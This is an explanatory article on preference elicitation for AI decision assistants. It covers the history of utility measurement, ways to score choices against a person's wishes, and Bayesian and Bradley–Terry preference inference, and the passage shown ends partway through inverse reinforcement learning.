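# Preference elicitation for AI decision assistants, and whether they choose better than people do unaided

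## What is preference elicitation, and what does a decision assistant do with it?

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers, so that someone or something else can recommend or decide for them. Suppose a person looking for a flat cares only about the monthly rent and the journey to work. Flat A costs £1,200 a month and is 50 minutes from the office. Flat B costs £1,500 a month and is 20 minutes away. A friend, a letting agent or a piece of software could choose for the person, but would need to know something that isn't in the listings, namely how much extra rent the person would pay to shorten the journey by a minute.

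A preference is a comparison: the person prefers B to A if they would rather have B. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. It works on the option's features, here rent and commute, and each feature has a weight, which sets how far a change in that feature moves the number. If the person would pay *w* pounds a month for each minute off the one-way journey, a simple utility function for flats is

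*u* = −(rent) − *w* × (minutes of commute)

Flat B costs £300 more than A and saves 30 minutes, so the two tie when *w* is 10. The person should take A if *w* is lower and B if it is higher. A third flat, C, is also available.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | *u* if *w* = 8 | *u* if *w* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,200 | 50 min | −1,600 | −1,950 |
| B | £1,500 | 20 min | −1,660 | −1,800 |
| C | £1,350 | 40 min | −1,670 | −1,950 |

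C beats A only if *w* is above 15, and beats B only if *w* is below 7.5. No weight meets both conditions, so an assistant can rule out C without asking the user anything. To choose between A and B, it only needs to know whether *w* is above or below 10. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), which treats questioning as a series of decisions under uncertainty, makes the general point that the best decision usually does not require full knowledge of the user's preferences.

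How much an assistant should learn about someone's preferences depends on what the information is for. The goal in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) is to find the true values of the customer's weights, while in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013) it is to elicit only enough to support a good decision. A company planning a product range probably wants the weights, but someone who needs a flat by Friday just wants a good decision.

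When a tenant is choosing between two flats, asking "would you pay £300 more to save half an hour each way?" is the same as asking which flat they want, so the assistant saves them no work. With four hundred flats, a single number for how much the tenant would pay for a shorter commute can rank them all, but the ranking is correct only if the formula has the right features and shape. Real tenants also care about noise and damp, and may find the fiftieth minute on a train worse than the tenth. Leaving out a feature that matters, or giving the formula the wrong shape, is called misspecification, an error in the assistant's model of the person. Practitioners accept some misspecification to keep the questioning short. They commonly assume that each feature adds its own separate amount to the total, and *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* warns that such assumptions rule out many common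 preferences.

### Three sources of evidence

An assistant can look for the weight in three places:

- Behaviour: where the person has lived before, which listings they opened and which they skipped. What a person's actual choices imply that they want is their revealed preference.
- Stated wishes: a description ("somewhere quiet, under £1,400"), a rating, or an answer to a question. These are stated preferences.
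- Feedback on proposals: the assistant shows a flat and the person takes it, turns it down or says what is wrong with it.

*I Want It That Way* (2023), on decision support with language models, divides preference elicitation methods into implicit ones, which learn from behaviour, and explicit ones, such as ratings, queries and critiques, which actively involve the person. Learning from behaviour takes no extra effort from the person, but an assistant may need to observe a lot of behaviour, and what it observes is ambiguous. For example, someone who lives 50 minutes from work may not mind the journey, or may not have found anywhere closer they could afford.

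Stated wishes are quicker to collect, but economists have long distrusted them. In 1942 Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman attacked an experiment in which the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked a subject to choose among imaginary goods. They held that a satisfactory experiment needs real reactions to real stimuli, as Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Feedback on proposals gives the person something concrete to react to, but what the assistant learns depends on which proposals it shows. People also contradict themselves from one reaction to the next, and *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) lists robustness to contradictory feedback among the main requirements for any method meant for practical use.

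### Predicting, recommending and deciding

The assistant can use the evidence to predict which flat the person will choose, to recommend one and leave the choice to them, or to make the choice itself and commit them to a lease.

Predicting a person's choices and recommending what they should choose require different things of the same model. Suppose the person habitually overlooks service charges. The model has to reproduce that oversight to predict what they will choose, but correct for it to give good advice. An assistant can therefore predict choices very accurately and still advise poorly, if its recommendations only repeat people's mistakes.

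Brafman and Domshlak, in a tutorial on how software handles preferences, distinguish systems that act on behalf of users from systems that support their decisions. In shopping software, the boundary is gradual. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves) at five levels of action: recommend, shortlist, put in the cart, go to checkout, and purchase. A mistaken purchase costs the user money, whereas a mistaken recommendation only takes a moment to look at. In one of the paper's test instructions, the user has delegated the purchase, wants it completed and does not want interruptions unless they are truly necessary. The paper also describes using a second, cheaper model to check the agent, based only on the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If this model finds the case for buying insufficient, the agent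 may go no further than asking for confirmation.

### A short history

The modern method of measuring a person's utility uses gambles and dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Suppose a person is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 with probability 0.4. We can set the utility of $500 at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1. If the person maximises expected utility (the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability), then $600 must have a utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. More questions of this kind give the utilities of other amounts.

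Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, tried this on people at Harvard in 1948–49. In Moscati's account, ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen repeatedly decided whether to accept bets on poker dice. If they accepted, they won a stated sum for beating the hand shown on a card and lost five cents otherwise. The experimenters varied the winnings until a subject accepted a given bet about half the time, and counted that as indifference. They obtained a utility curve for every subject but one, whose choices were too erratic. They then used the curves to predict choices among more complicated bets, and judged the predictions right in their general direction but "not so good as might be hoped". Fitting a model to some of a person's choices and testing it on others follows the same design.

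Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, soon found a flaw in it. Gamblers do not take odds at face value. If the experimenter does not know what probabilities a subject has in mind, both the probabilities and the utilities in the formula are unknown, and the bets cannot determine either. Assistants that learn from behaviour face a similar problem whenever a choice could reflect either a taste or a mistaken belief.

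Decision analysts used the theory to advise people. In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002), one of the field's founders, describes how he and his wife considered an offer he received from Harvard in 1957 while he was at Columbia. Neither post was better in every respect, so they compared the two on ten objectives, and Harvard came out well ahead. In the summer of 1964, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Raiffa found that reports often neglected competing objectives and so optimised the wrong thing. He and his student Ralph Keeney later developed multi-attribute utility theory, which covers options with several features at once; the flat formula is a very simple instance. At that time, a human analyst elicited the preferences. When Raiffa and his colleague Robert Schlaifer collected probability judgements from business experts, they learned to ask each question in two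 ways and confront the contradictions openly.

Marketers needed a method that would work on hundreds or thousands of people. They developed conjoint analysis, which infers the weight of each feature from people's reactions to whole products. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) traces it to a theoretical paper by Luce and Tukey in 1964 and a first marketing article by Green and Rao in 1971. Its main example is a study of credit cards with 12 features, from the annual fee to airport club admission, each at two to six levels, which makes 186,624 possible cards. The researchers selected 64 of them by experimental design and showed each respondent only eight, to be rated from 0 to 100 for how likely the respondent would be to sign up. From such ratings, together with direct questions about the features, an analyst estimates how much utility each level of each feature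 contributes, and can add up the contributions for any card, including cards nobody has seen. By the 1980s, commercial software was choosing later comparisons based on earlier answers, which is adaptive elicitation. Sellers wanted these methods for the first of the three jobs, predicting what buyers would choose.

Recommender systems use similar methods to help the buyer. The obstacle was what *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* calls the "preference bottleneck". Once a system has a traveller's preferences, computing the best option is usually straightforward, but there are far too many airline itineraries for the traveller to rank. One solution is to draw on other people's preferences. MovieFinder, the experimental film recommender in *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, used a measure of how close one set of preferences is to another. Collaborative filtering,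 familiar from online shops, compares users' behaviour and recommends what similar users liked.

Language models let people simply say what they want, and let the software do more for them afterwards, including buying. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents in a simulated shop with over a million products, where the agent has to draw out the attributes, options (such as size) and maximum budget that the user has in mind. The user is also simulated, with preferences written in advance, so the test can show whether an agent recovers and satisfies those preferences, but not whether a real shopper would have done worse alone. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. According to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), the company counted more than 10 million users in the US and Canada within a month and a half and says that shopping is the most common use. People seem to accept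 most of what these agents do, but surveys that NPR cites find that trust drops sharply at checkout. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before it buys.

### Why people choose badly on their own

An unaided choice is one a person makes without a recommendation or a structured aid. An assistant can improve on it only where it falls short of what the person wants, which can happen in at least four ways.

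*Even swaps*, an article on a method for making trade-offs, argues that the real difficulty in choosing is that each objective comes in its own units. Having more options and objectives, the more familiar problem, also adds trade-offs. CMU's *Making Decisions*, a set of course slides, works through a case similar to the flat. Alan must choose among five offices by commute, access to clients, services, space and cost. The Baranov office has the shortest commute, at 20 minutes, but gets a C for services and puts him within reach of 70% of his customers. The Montana office is five minutes further away, but gets an A and puts him within reach of 85%. Five options and five objectives make 25 entries to hold in mind, some in minutes, some in percentages and some in letter grades. *Even swaps* adds that people have mostly handled such problems with instinct and common sense, but this is a practitioner's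 observation, not a measurement of how much worse the resulting choices are.

One story illustrates both limited attention and ignorance of the options. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston whom NPR interviewed, asked Muse to clear out his old emails. It found a receipt for dress shirts and an advertisement for the same shirts at a lower price, which Lindsey had not connected. When the shop refused to match the price, Muse suggested wording to request a one-time exception, and he got $54.11 back. He told NPR that he "never would have thought of it". This is one anecdote from a pleased customer, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. Still, helping him required no knowledge of his tastes beyond the safe guess that he would rather pay less.

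Users may lack more than knowledge of the options. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often know too little to have a complete preference, in which case the preference forms during the questioning and the assistant influences it.

People's choices can also be inconsistent. Mosteller and Nogee's subjects would accept a bet on one occasion and refuse it on another. In 1955 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes tried to measure how much seven music students valued various classical records. Moscati reports that so many of the choices ran in circles (the first record over the second, the second over the third, the third over the first) that the results were much less useful. This was probably because the records seemed too much alike. If so, the mistakes mattered little, since the wrong choice between near-equals is almost as good as the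 right one.

Some inconsistency in people's choices follows a pattern. Simonsohn (2006), in *New Yorkers Commute More Everywhere*, used American survey data to follow people who moved between cities. The longer the average commute in the city they had left, the longer the commute they chose in the new one. When they moved again within the new city, their new choice of commute undid the old city's influence. They would have had no reason to change if people from long-commute cities simply minded travelling less. It is less clear whether the first choice came from a distorted sense of what counts as a long journey or from not yet knowing the new city. *Persistence of commuting habits* finds the same influence of past commutes in German employment records, and also shows that workers are more likely to move again the further their commuting time is from the local average. An assistant that had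 inferred how much a mover minds commuting from their first home in the new city would have carried the old city's influence into its next recommendation.

Whether an assistant does better than this depends partly on how "better" is defined, because the chooser is the only authority on what the right choice was. Suppose for now that the true weight is known to be £15 a minute. A person who takes flat A gives up 150 points of utility compared with flat B, and that loss is their regret. An assistant's advantage is the expected utility of its choice minus that of the person's unaided choice, so if it would have picked B, its advantage is also 150 points.

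This raises three questions. How does an assistant get from behaviour, statements and feedback to a weight? Is the choice it then makes or recommends better than the one the person would have made alone? And do better elicitation methods increase that gain? A yes to the second question doesn't imply a yes to the third, because the assistant's whole advantage might come from having read all four hundred listings, with only a rough idea of the weight. Among the three flats above, B is the best choice whenever *w* is over 10, so an assistant that already knows this much about *w* would not choose better by learning that it is exactly 15.

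## How can a choice be scored when only the chooser's wishes count?

Suppose a tenant looks through four hundred listings and takes flat A, and an assistant would have picked flat B. If the right flat is by definition the one the tenant chose, then the assistant was wrong. Under that definition, the assistant can at best match the tenant, however much it knows, and no experiment could show that it chooses better. To find out whether assistants choose better, a researcher needs some evidence of what the tenant wants besides that one choice.

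| Yardstick | What counts as the right answer | Can the assistant outscore the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | The person's own later choices | No |
| Repeat-choice agreement | The person's earlier answer to the same question | No, it measures only the person |
| Later choice from a short list | What the person picks with a few finalists side by side | Yes |
| Willingness to switch | What the person keeps after seeing every option | Yes |
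| Regret under an assigned utility function | The best option by a formula that the experimenter hands out | Yes |
| Avoidance of dominated options | Any option that no other option plainly beats | Yes, if the person picks a dominated one |
| Later satisfaction | Whatever leaves the person more content | Yes |

### What a match rate can hide

The match rate is popular because it requires only more choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then asked Claude, a language model, to predict each person's choices in 13 new pairs. They did not tell people that the new choices would be the benchmark, in case anyone tried to agree with the model. Given a person's earlier choices, Claude matched 99% of the later ones on easy questions, where one lottery was much better, and 69% on hard ones. With no information about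 the person, it still matched 65% across all questions, so a match rate means little without such a baseline.

When the assistant and the person disagree, either may be wrong. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. If they chose twice, their choices would agree 68% of the time, because both would be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A simulated copy of the person that erred just as often would also match their next choice only 68% of the time. An assistant that always picked the better option would match it 80% of the time, and every mismatch would be the person's mistake.

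So a match rate below 100% may hide a better chooser, and repeat-choice agreement is not a strict ceiling on the match rate. For a person who is right with probability *p*, the assistant's match rate exceeds repeat-choice agreement by

*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*)

which is positive whenever *p* lies between 0.5 and 1. Some work on digital twins, models built to answer as a particular person would, reports the match rate as a share of repeat-choice agreement. In this example that share would be 118%.

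An assistant with an 80% match rate can also choose worse than the person does. Suppose a person faces ten pairs and gets only the first eight right. One assistant gets all ten right, so it differs from the person on the last two. Another repeats the person's two mistakes and adds two of its own. Both assistants match the person on eight pairs, but the second is right on only six.

The arithmetic also depends on mistakes being independent. A tenant who overlooks service charges will probably overlook them next week too. Their repeat-choice agreement could then be 100% despite the mistake, and an assistant that allowed for the charges would lose points for every correction. Even if mistakes are independent, 68% agreement could come from someone who picks the better option 80% of the time or someone who picks it 20% of the time.

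### How often people reverse themselves

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten questions about lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die. In three questions, one lottery dominated the other, meaning it gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. In three more, one lottery was clearly better, for example 100 tokens on every face against 20 tokens on three faces and 101 on the fourth. The other four questions were hard, for example 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth against an even chance of 16 or 94.

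The students answered each question three times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of them changed their answer to at least one question. Changes were less common on any single question, with between 39% and 51% of the students changing their answer to each hard question and at most 6% to each of the others. The chooser who is right 80% of the time would change answers on 48% of hard questions (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³), and on at least one of four hard questions 93% of the time. So 80% is a realistic figure for hard choices, provided the changes are mistakes.

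People who answer the same question differently may be doing so on purpose. In a later part of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked students seven of the questions three times in a row, and told them in advance about the repetition. 71% changed an answer, although they had no new information and hardly any time for their tastes to shift. They were not building a portfolio either, because the experimenters paid for only one round, drawn at random. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who reported changing their answers said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge. When the experimenters offered to let a simulated coin decide for a fee of one token (five cents), 29% of the students accepted at least once.

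The behaviour extends beyond small gambles. With stakes ten times higher, half the subjects in a follow-up still changed their answer to a single question. So did 34% when the question was about getting different sums of money at different times, and 42% when it was about dividing money between people. Agranov and Ortoleva also cite a study of university admissions in Germany, where applicants submit several rankings of universities at once and only one counts. A significant fraction submitted conflicting rankings, even where they had no strategic reason to.

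Researchers still disagree about whether people want to mix. In a further experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects randomise openly, and most chose to do so in most questions. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the possible explanations, and attributes most mixing to choices that vary from one occasion to the next and only a small share to a taste for mixing or the lack of a settled preference.

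If people vary their answers on purpose, the inference from the 80/68 example fails. Neither answer is an error, so there is no better option for the assistant to pick every time, and a match rate of 80% does not understate how well the assistant chooses.

The same experiment fits poorly with the noisy choice model, in which people err more often when the options are close in value. In one question, the two lotteries differed by only half a token in average payout, yet just 6% of the students wavered, because one lottery dominated the other. In the hard question with 38 and 77 tokens, the average payouts differed by more than seven tokens, yet 39% wavered. People seem to reverse themselves when they have to choose between competing attractions, such as a safe minimum and a high maximum. An assistant therefore can't assume that little is at stake when a user wavers.

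### Why consistency is not accuracy

Some studies score a chooser on whether their choices are consistent with each other. Preferences are transitive if, for example, someone who prefers stocks to bonds and bonds to cash also prefers stocks to cash. Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, put these three comparisons to 1,272 people and to 1,350 survey respondents simulated by the language model GPT-4. The model's orderings were transitive 98.7% of the time, and the people's were transitive 84.4% of the time.

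Much of the machine's lead over people comes from one answer option. People could say that they were indifferent between two investments, and someone who is indifferent between stocks and bonds and between bonds and cash, but prefers stocks to cash, counts as intransitive. None of the simulated respondents answered "indifferent". Among the people who never did so either, 95.7% had transitive orderings, compared with 72.0% of those who gave that answer at least once. Written explanations from the people who answered "indifferent" suggest that many knew little about investing and used it to mean that they were unsure.

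More importantly, the simulated respondents were not advising anyone, so there was no user whose wishes their rankings could match or miss. A program that always ranks investments alphabetically (bonds, cash, stocks) is perfectly transitive but uses no information about its user. When Fedyk and colleagues didn't tell GPT-4 what kind of respondent to play, its ratings were closest to those of young people with high incomes in 83% of runs, though this group makes up less than 30% of the population. An older user with a low income who relied on it would get coherent advice better suited to a younger, richer person.

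Fedyk and colleagues suggest that transitivity is one area where AI can help debias people. An assistant could point out a contradiction, but transitivity alone doesn't determine which preference to change. Suppose a person prefers stocks to bonds, bonds to cash, and cash to stocks. Reversing any one of these answers removes the circle. Reversing the first puts bonds on top, reversing the second puts cash on top, and reversing the third puts stocks on top. Each repair changes only one answer, so the assistant could justify any of the three investments.

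### Yardsticks that let the assistant win

An experimenter can ask the tenant to judge again from a short list with flats A and B side by side, without saying who picked which. With so few flats to compare, limited attention is no longer the obstacle, and a tenant who now picks B is overruling their own earlier choice.

Another way is to show the tenant everything and ask whether they want to switch, but their answer can depend on which flat they already hold. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recall an experiment in which students put a money value on a coffee mug. Students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Students who had just received the mug and were deciding whether to sell it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups could go home with the same things. A tenant who holds A may likewise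 refuse B simply because they already have A. Switching is therefore good evidence for B, but refusing is only weak evidence for A.

The bias favours an assistant that acts first and asks afterwards. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which a scheme automatically enrols a woman called Mary in a cheap, basic health plan. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. If she would have been just as content with a more expensive plan as the default, we can't judge from her contentment which plan suits her better.

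An experimenter can avoid these difficulties by telling people what to want. The experimenter gives each subject a card saying that a minute of commuting is worth £15, pays them according to the utility of the flat they pick, and can then calculate their regret exactly. Such an experiment measures how well people and assistants search and calculate. It can also measure how well an assistant elicits the £15 figure, but this is much easier than usual because the subject can read the figure off the card, while real tenants have to work out how much they mind commuting.

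Choosing a dominated option is an error we can identify without a card. Suppose a flat D costs £1,550 a month and is 25 minutes from the office. Flat B is both cheaper and closer, so anyone who cares only about rent and commute, and wants less of each, should prefer B, however they weight the two. Choosing flat C is less clearly a mistake, even though C is never the best under the formula. A tenant who can tolerate its 40 minutes on a train but dreads 50 could sensibly take it, so we can call C a mistake only if we trust the shape of the formula.

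Even Infante and colleagues, who reject most claims that people's preferences are mistaken, accept that overpaying for energy is an error. Rival suppliers sell exactly the same product, and customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to buy from the cheapest. But people seldom choose a dominated option when they can see that it is dominated, as the students' steady answers to such questions suggest. The test is therefore useful mainly where dominance is hard to see, and it can't score trade-offs, where people need an assistant to know their preferences.

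Later satisfaction also reflects the trade-offs. However, the tenant lives in only one flat, so nobody learns how content they would have been in the other. A researcher could address this by randomly assigning some people to receive the assistant's choice and comparing the two groups. Reported satisfaction can also depend on the survey. Infante and colleagues point out that when people judge their lives as a whole, the weight they give to each part depends on what they are attending to. Flat B could therefore look better in a survey that opens with questions about the journey to work than in one that opens with questions about money.

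### Is there a true preference behind the mistakes?

Saying that a person chose wrongly by their own standards assumes that they wanted something other than what they chose. Economists disagree about whether people always have such a preference. Behavioural welfare economists try to keep people's preferences as the measure of their welfare while accepting that people often choose badly. Their usual method, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification, is to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning.

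Economists have proposed several ways to score a choice by the chooser's own wishes. Thaler and Sunstein appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Bernheim and Rangel stay closer to actual choices. They discard those made when something impaired the person's ability to take in or process information, and rank two options only if the remaining choices between them agree. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a problem much like an assistant's, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. Their method fits a model that includes the usual human distortions, such as overweighting small probabilities, then removes the distortions and chooses by the preferences that remain.

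People sometimes correct their own choices after seeing them laid out differently. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, he could have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he could have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million. At first he preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, a combination that expected utility theory rules out. Then he pictured both choices as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes. On the other eleven, both choices are between $500,000 for sure and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the sure sum, changed his second answer, and wrote that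 he had "corrected an error".

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but deny that he uncovered a preference he had held all along. In their view, he had two conflicting inclinations and used a third to choose between them, though nothing shows that the third was the one to trust.

The critics' main argument concerns Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. Suppose Joe had perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control, so that he knew exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He might still have no way to calculate how much enjoyment is worth how much health. Then he would break no rule of reasoning by taking whichever caught his eye, and his choice would still depend on the display even though he made no errors. The critics say that economists who assume otherwise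 imagine an "inner rational agent" inside each person, without psychological evidence that one exists.

Hausman (2016) questions this criticism in *On the Econ within*, arguing that we can work out what matters to Joe without imagining anyone inside him. If Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. An assistant could collect this kind of evidence.

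In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say that regret depends on the setting as much as the choice did. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and not hungry. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might equally have regretted the fruit while standing in the cafeteria. Asking him which mood represents his true self doesn't settle the matter, because his answer may also depend on where he is. Scoring choices by later satisfaction has a similar problem, since the researcher decides when to ask.

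A defender of purification can also drop the assumption of an inner agent and define a person's corrected preferences as the coherent set closest to the ones they have. But in the circle of stocks, bonds and cash, three repairs are equally close, so this definition gives no single answer. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and finds limitations in his alternative, which judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Sugden stands by his criticism in a response to commentators on his book *The Community of Advantage*.

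A doctor still has to treat a patient whose answers are inconsistent. Infante and colleagues don't object to making the answers consistent, which they call regularisation, in order to reach a decision, as long as nobody claims to have corrected the patient's errors. On their view, an assistant may do the same for its user, but the result cannot be counted as an improvement on what the user would have chosen unaided.

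This puts more of an assistant's advantage in doubt for some choices than for others. Both sides can accept that a customer is better off paying less for the same electricity. They disagree about cases like one field experiment, in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to ask for something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose just after lunch. If an assistant orders an apple for one of these workers, a researcher has to decide whether the worker's wishes after lunch or in the late afternoon count before scoring the order.

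## How does an assistant infer preferences from choices, behaviour and feedback?

A tenant turns down one flat and takes another that costs £100 a month more but is ten minutes closer to work. They may care a great deal about the journey, or they may care only a little and have picked the worse flat by their own standards. One choice can't prove either explanation, but it makes the first more likely than it was before. An assistant can calculate how much more likely if it has a rule for how probable each choice is, given what the person wants.

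The usual rule is the noisy choice model, which gives the probability that a person picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*U*_A − *U*_B) / β))

where *U*_A and *U*_B are the two utilities and β sets the amount of noise. If the utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. A larger β means noisier choices. With a lead of 1, the person picks A 73% of the time if β is 1, but only 55% of the time if β is 5.

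### From choices to a weight

A flat's utility is still minus the rent minus *w* times the commute, but we now measure rent in hundreds of pounds and the commute in tens of minutes to keep the numbers small. Suppose the assistant assigns probability one-half to each of *w* = 0.5 and *w* = 2 (£5 and £20 for each minute saved) and takes β to be 1. In this example, flat A is £100 cheaper than flat B and ten minutes further away, so *U*_A − *U*_B = 1 − *w*.

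| | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *U*_A − *U*_B | 0.5 | −1 |
| Probability of taking A | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Probability of taking B | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The person takes B. By Bayes's rule, the probability that *w* is 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38) = 0.66. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.79.

Even the first choice can change the assistant's advice. Suppose another flat is also ten minutes closer than A but costs £140 more, so it is worth the money only if *w* is above 1.4. Before seeing any choices, the assistant's average estimate of *w* was 1.25, so it would have recommended A. After one choice the average is 1.49, so it should recommend the more expensive flat, although it is only 66% sure that *w* is 2.

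How much the assistant should change its estimate depends on β. The same choice would raise the probability to 0.93 if β were 0.2, but only to 0.54 if β were 5. An assistant that overestimates how carefully people choose will set β too low and draw conclusions too quickly.

Usually the assistant has to estimate β as well, and it can't do that by repeating one question. A person with *w* = 2 and β = 1 takes B 73% of the time, and so does a person with *w* = 3 and β = 2. The assistant can tell them apart by offering a different trade-off, such as a flat that is £250 cheaper and ten minutes further away. The person with *w* = 2 takes it 62% of the time, and the person with *w* = 3 takes it 44% of the time. This works because the formula fixes the weight on rent. If every weight were free, we could double all the utilities and β together without changing how often people choose each option. *Learning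 Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, describes this ambiguity for models of this kind in general.

The formula also leaves the source of the noise open. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that, in the standard economic account, people always pick what is best for them, but partly for reasons the observer can't see. If those hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those given above. The same formula therefore fits a tenant who chose B by mistake and one who chose it for a balcony the listing didn't mention, although an adviser should correct only the mistake.

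### From pairwise feedback to a reward model

Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry model to learn which answers people like. It gives every item a score, or utility, and uses the difference between two scores to predict which item a person will pick. Thurstone proposed a closely related model in 1927. According to *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), the two models differ only in their noise, which makes the difference between two utilities follow a normal distribution in Thurstone's model and a logistic one in Bradley and Terry's. Researchers like pairwise questions because they are easy to answer. In MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, the computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis says that people find it very hard to give one item a score such as 4.37, but much easier to say which of two they like better.

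In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives each answer a score *f*. Training adjusts the network to make the picks that people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(*f*(chosen) − *f*(rejected))))]

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 0.5 above the other, it gives that pick a probability of 0.62, and training widens the lead in proportion to the shortfall from 1, which is 0.38. If the chosen answer scores 1 below the other, the probability is 0.27 and the shortfall is 0.73, so this more surprising pick moves the scores almost twice as far. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a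 Human-like Model*, cite a project that learned a utility function for summaries in this way, by asking people to pick the best of several summaries of a text. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same formula to rank whole AI models by people's choices between their answers.

A reward model of this kind gives each answer a single score for all users. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The model will score short answers about 0.4 higher, just as it would if every rater preferred short answers 60% of the time. It treats disagreement between people as random variation in each person's choices, and users who always want long answers get short ones.

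### What a third option adds

An assistant could serve a user better if it knew which tastes go together. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved that an assistant can't learn this from choices between two options at a time.

Choices between pairs of options don't always reveal how people would choose among three, as a puzzle about buses that the economist Gerard Debreu published in 1960 shows. Suppose commuters split evenly between a blue bus and a red bus. A second company then starts running red buses, and commuters split evenly between any two of the three. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that each bus will get a third of the passengers, so two thirds of commuters will travel on red buses. But if people mainly care about colour, half will still take the blue bus and the two red ones will share the rest. No number of pairwise choices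 can distinguish these cases, because every pair splits evenly in both. An assistant can distinguish them by asking people to choose among all three buses.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a model where utilities follow a joint normal distribution. They show that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise choices, but that choices among three items identify a single pattern, apart from shifts and rescaling that don't affect choices. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items, which is feasible for a menu but demanding for a large catalogue.

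They then tested how much this helps to predict which of two items a person prefers, given that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data in which no item was better on average but tastes were strongly correlated, the standard model did no better than chance, while a model trained on choices among three items was right 79% of the time. On real data the gain mostly disappeared. Accuracy rose from 66% to 68% on one set of sushi rankings, and both models scored 61% on ratings of jokes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some items in these collections are more popular than others, which the standard model captures well enough.

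Correlations matter more when someone draws up a short list. The standard model's best two-item sushi menu is fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular, but largely with the same people. The model trained on threes pairs tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people found a favourite on this model's menus of two or three items. An assistant that knows little about a new tenant could likewise show one flat near the office and one cheap flat further out, instead of two near the office.

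### Inferring goals from sequences of actions

Much of what people do is preparation for something else. A tenant may spend a year in a cheap flat 50 minutes from work to save for a deposit. An assistant that treats this as a single choice will conclude that they don't mind commuting. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses a sequence of actions to infer the reward the person seems to be pursuing. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and finds the actions that earn the most of it.

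For this the assistant needs a model of the person's situation: the states they can be in, the actions open to them in each state, and where each action is likely to lead. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

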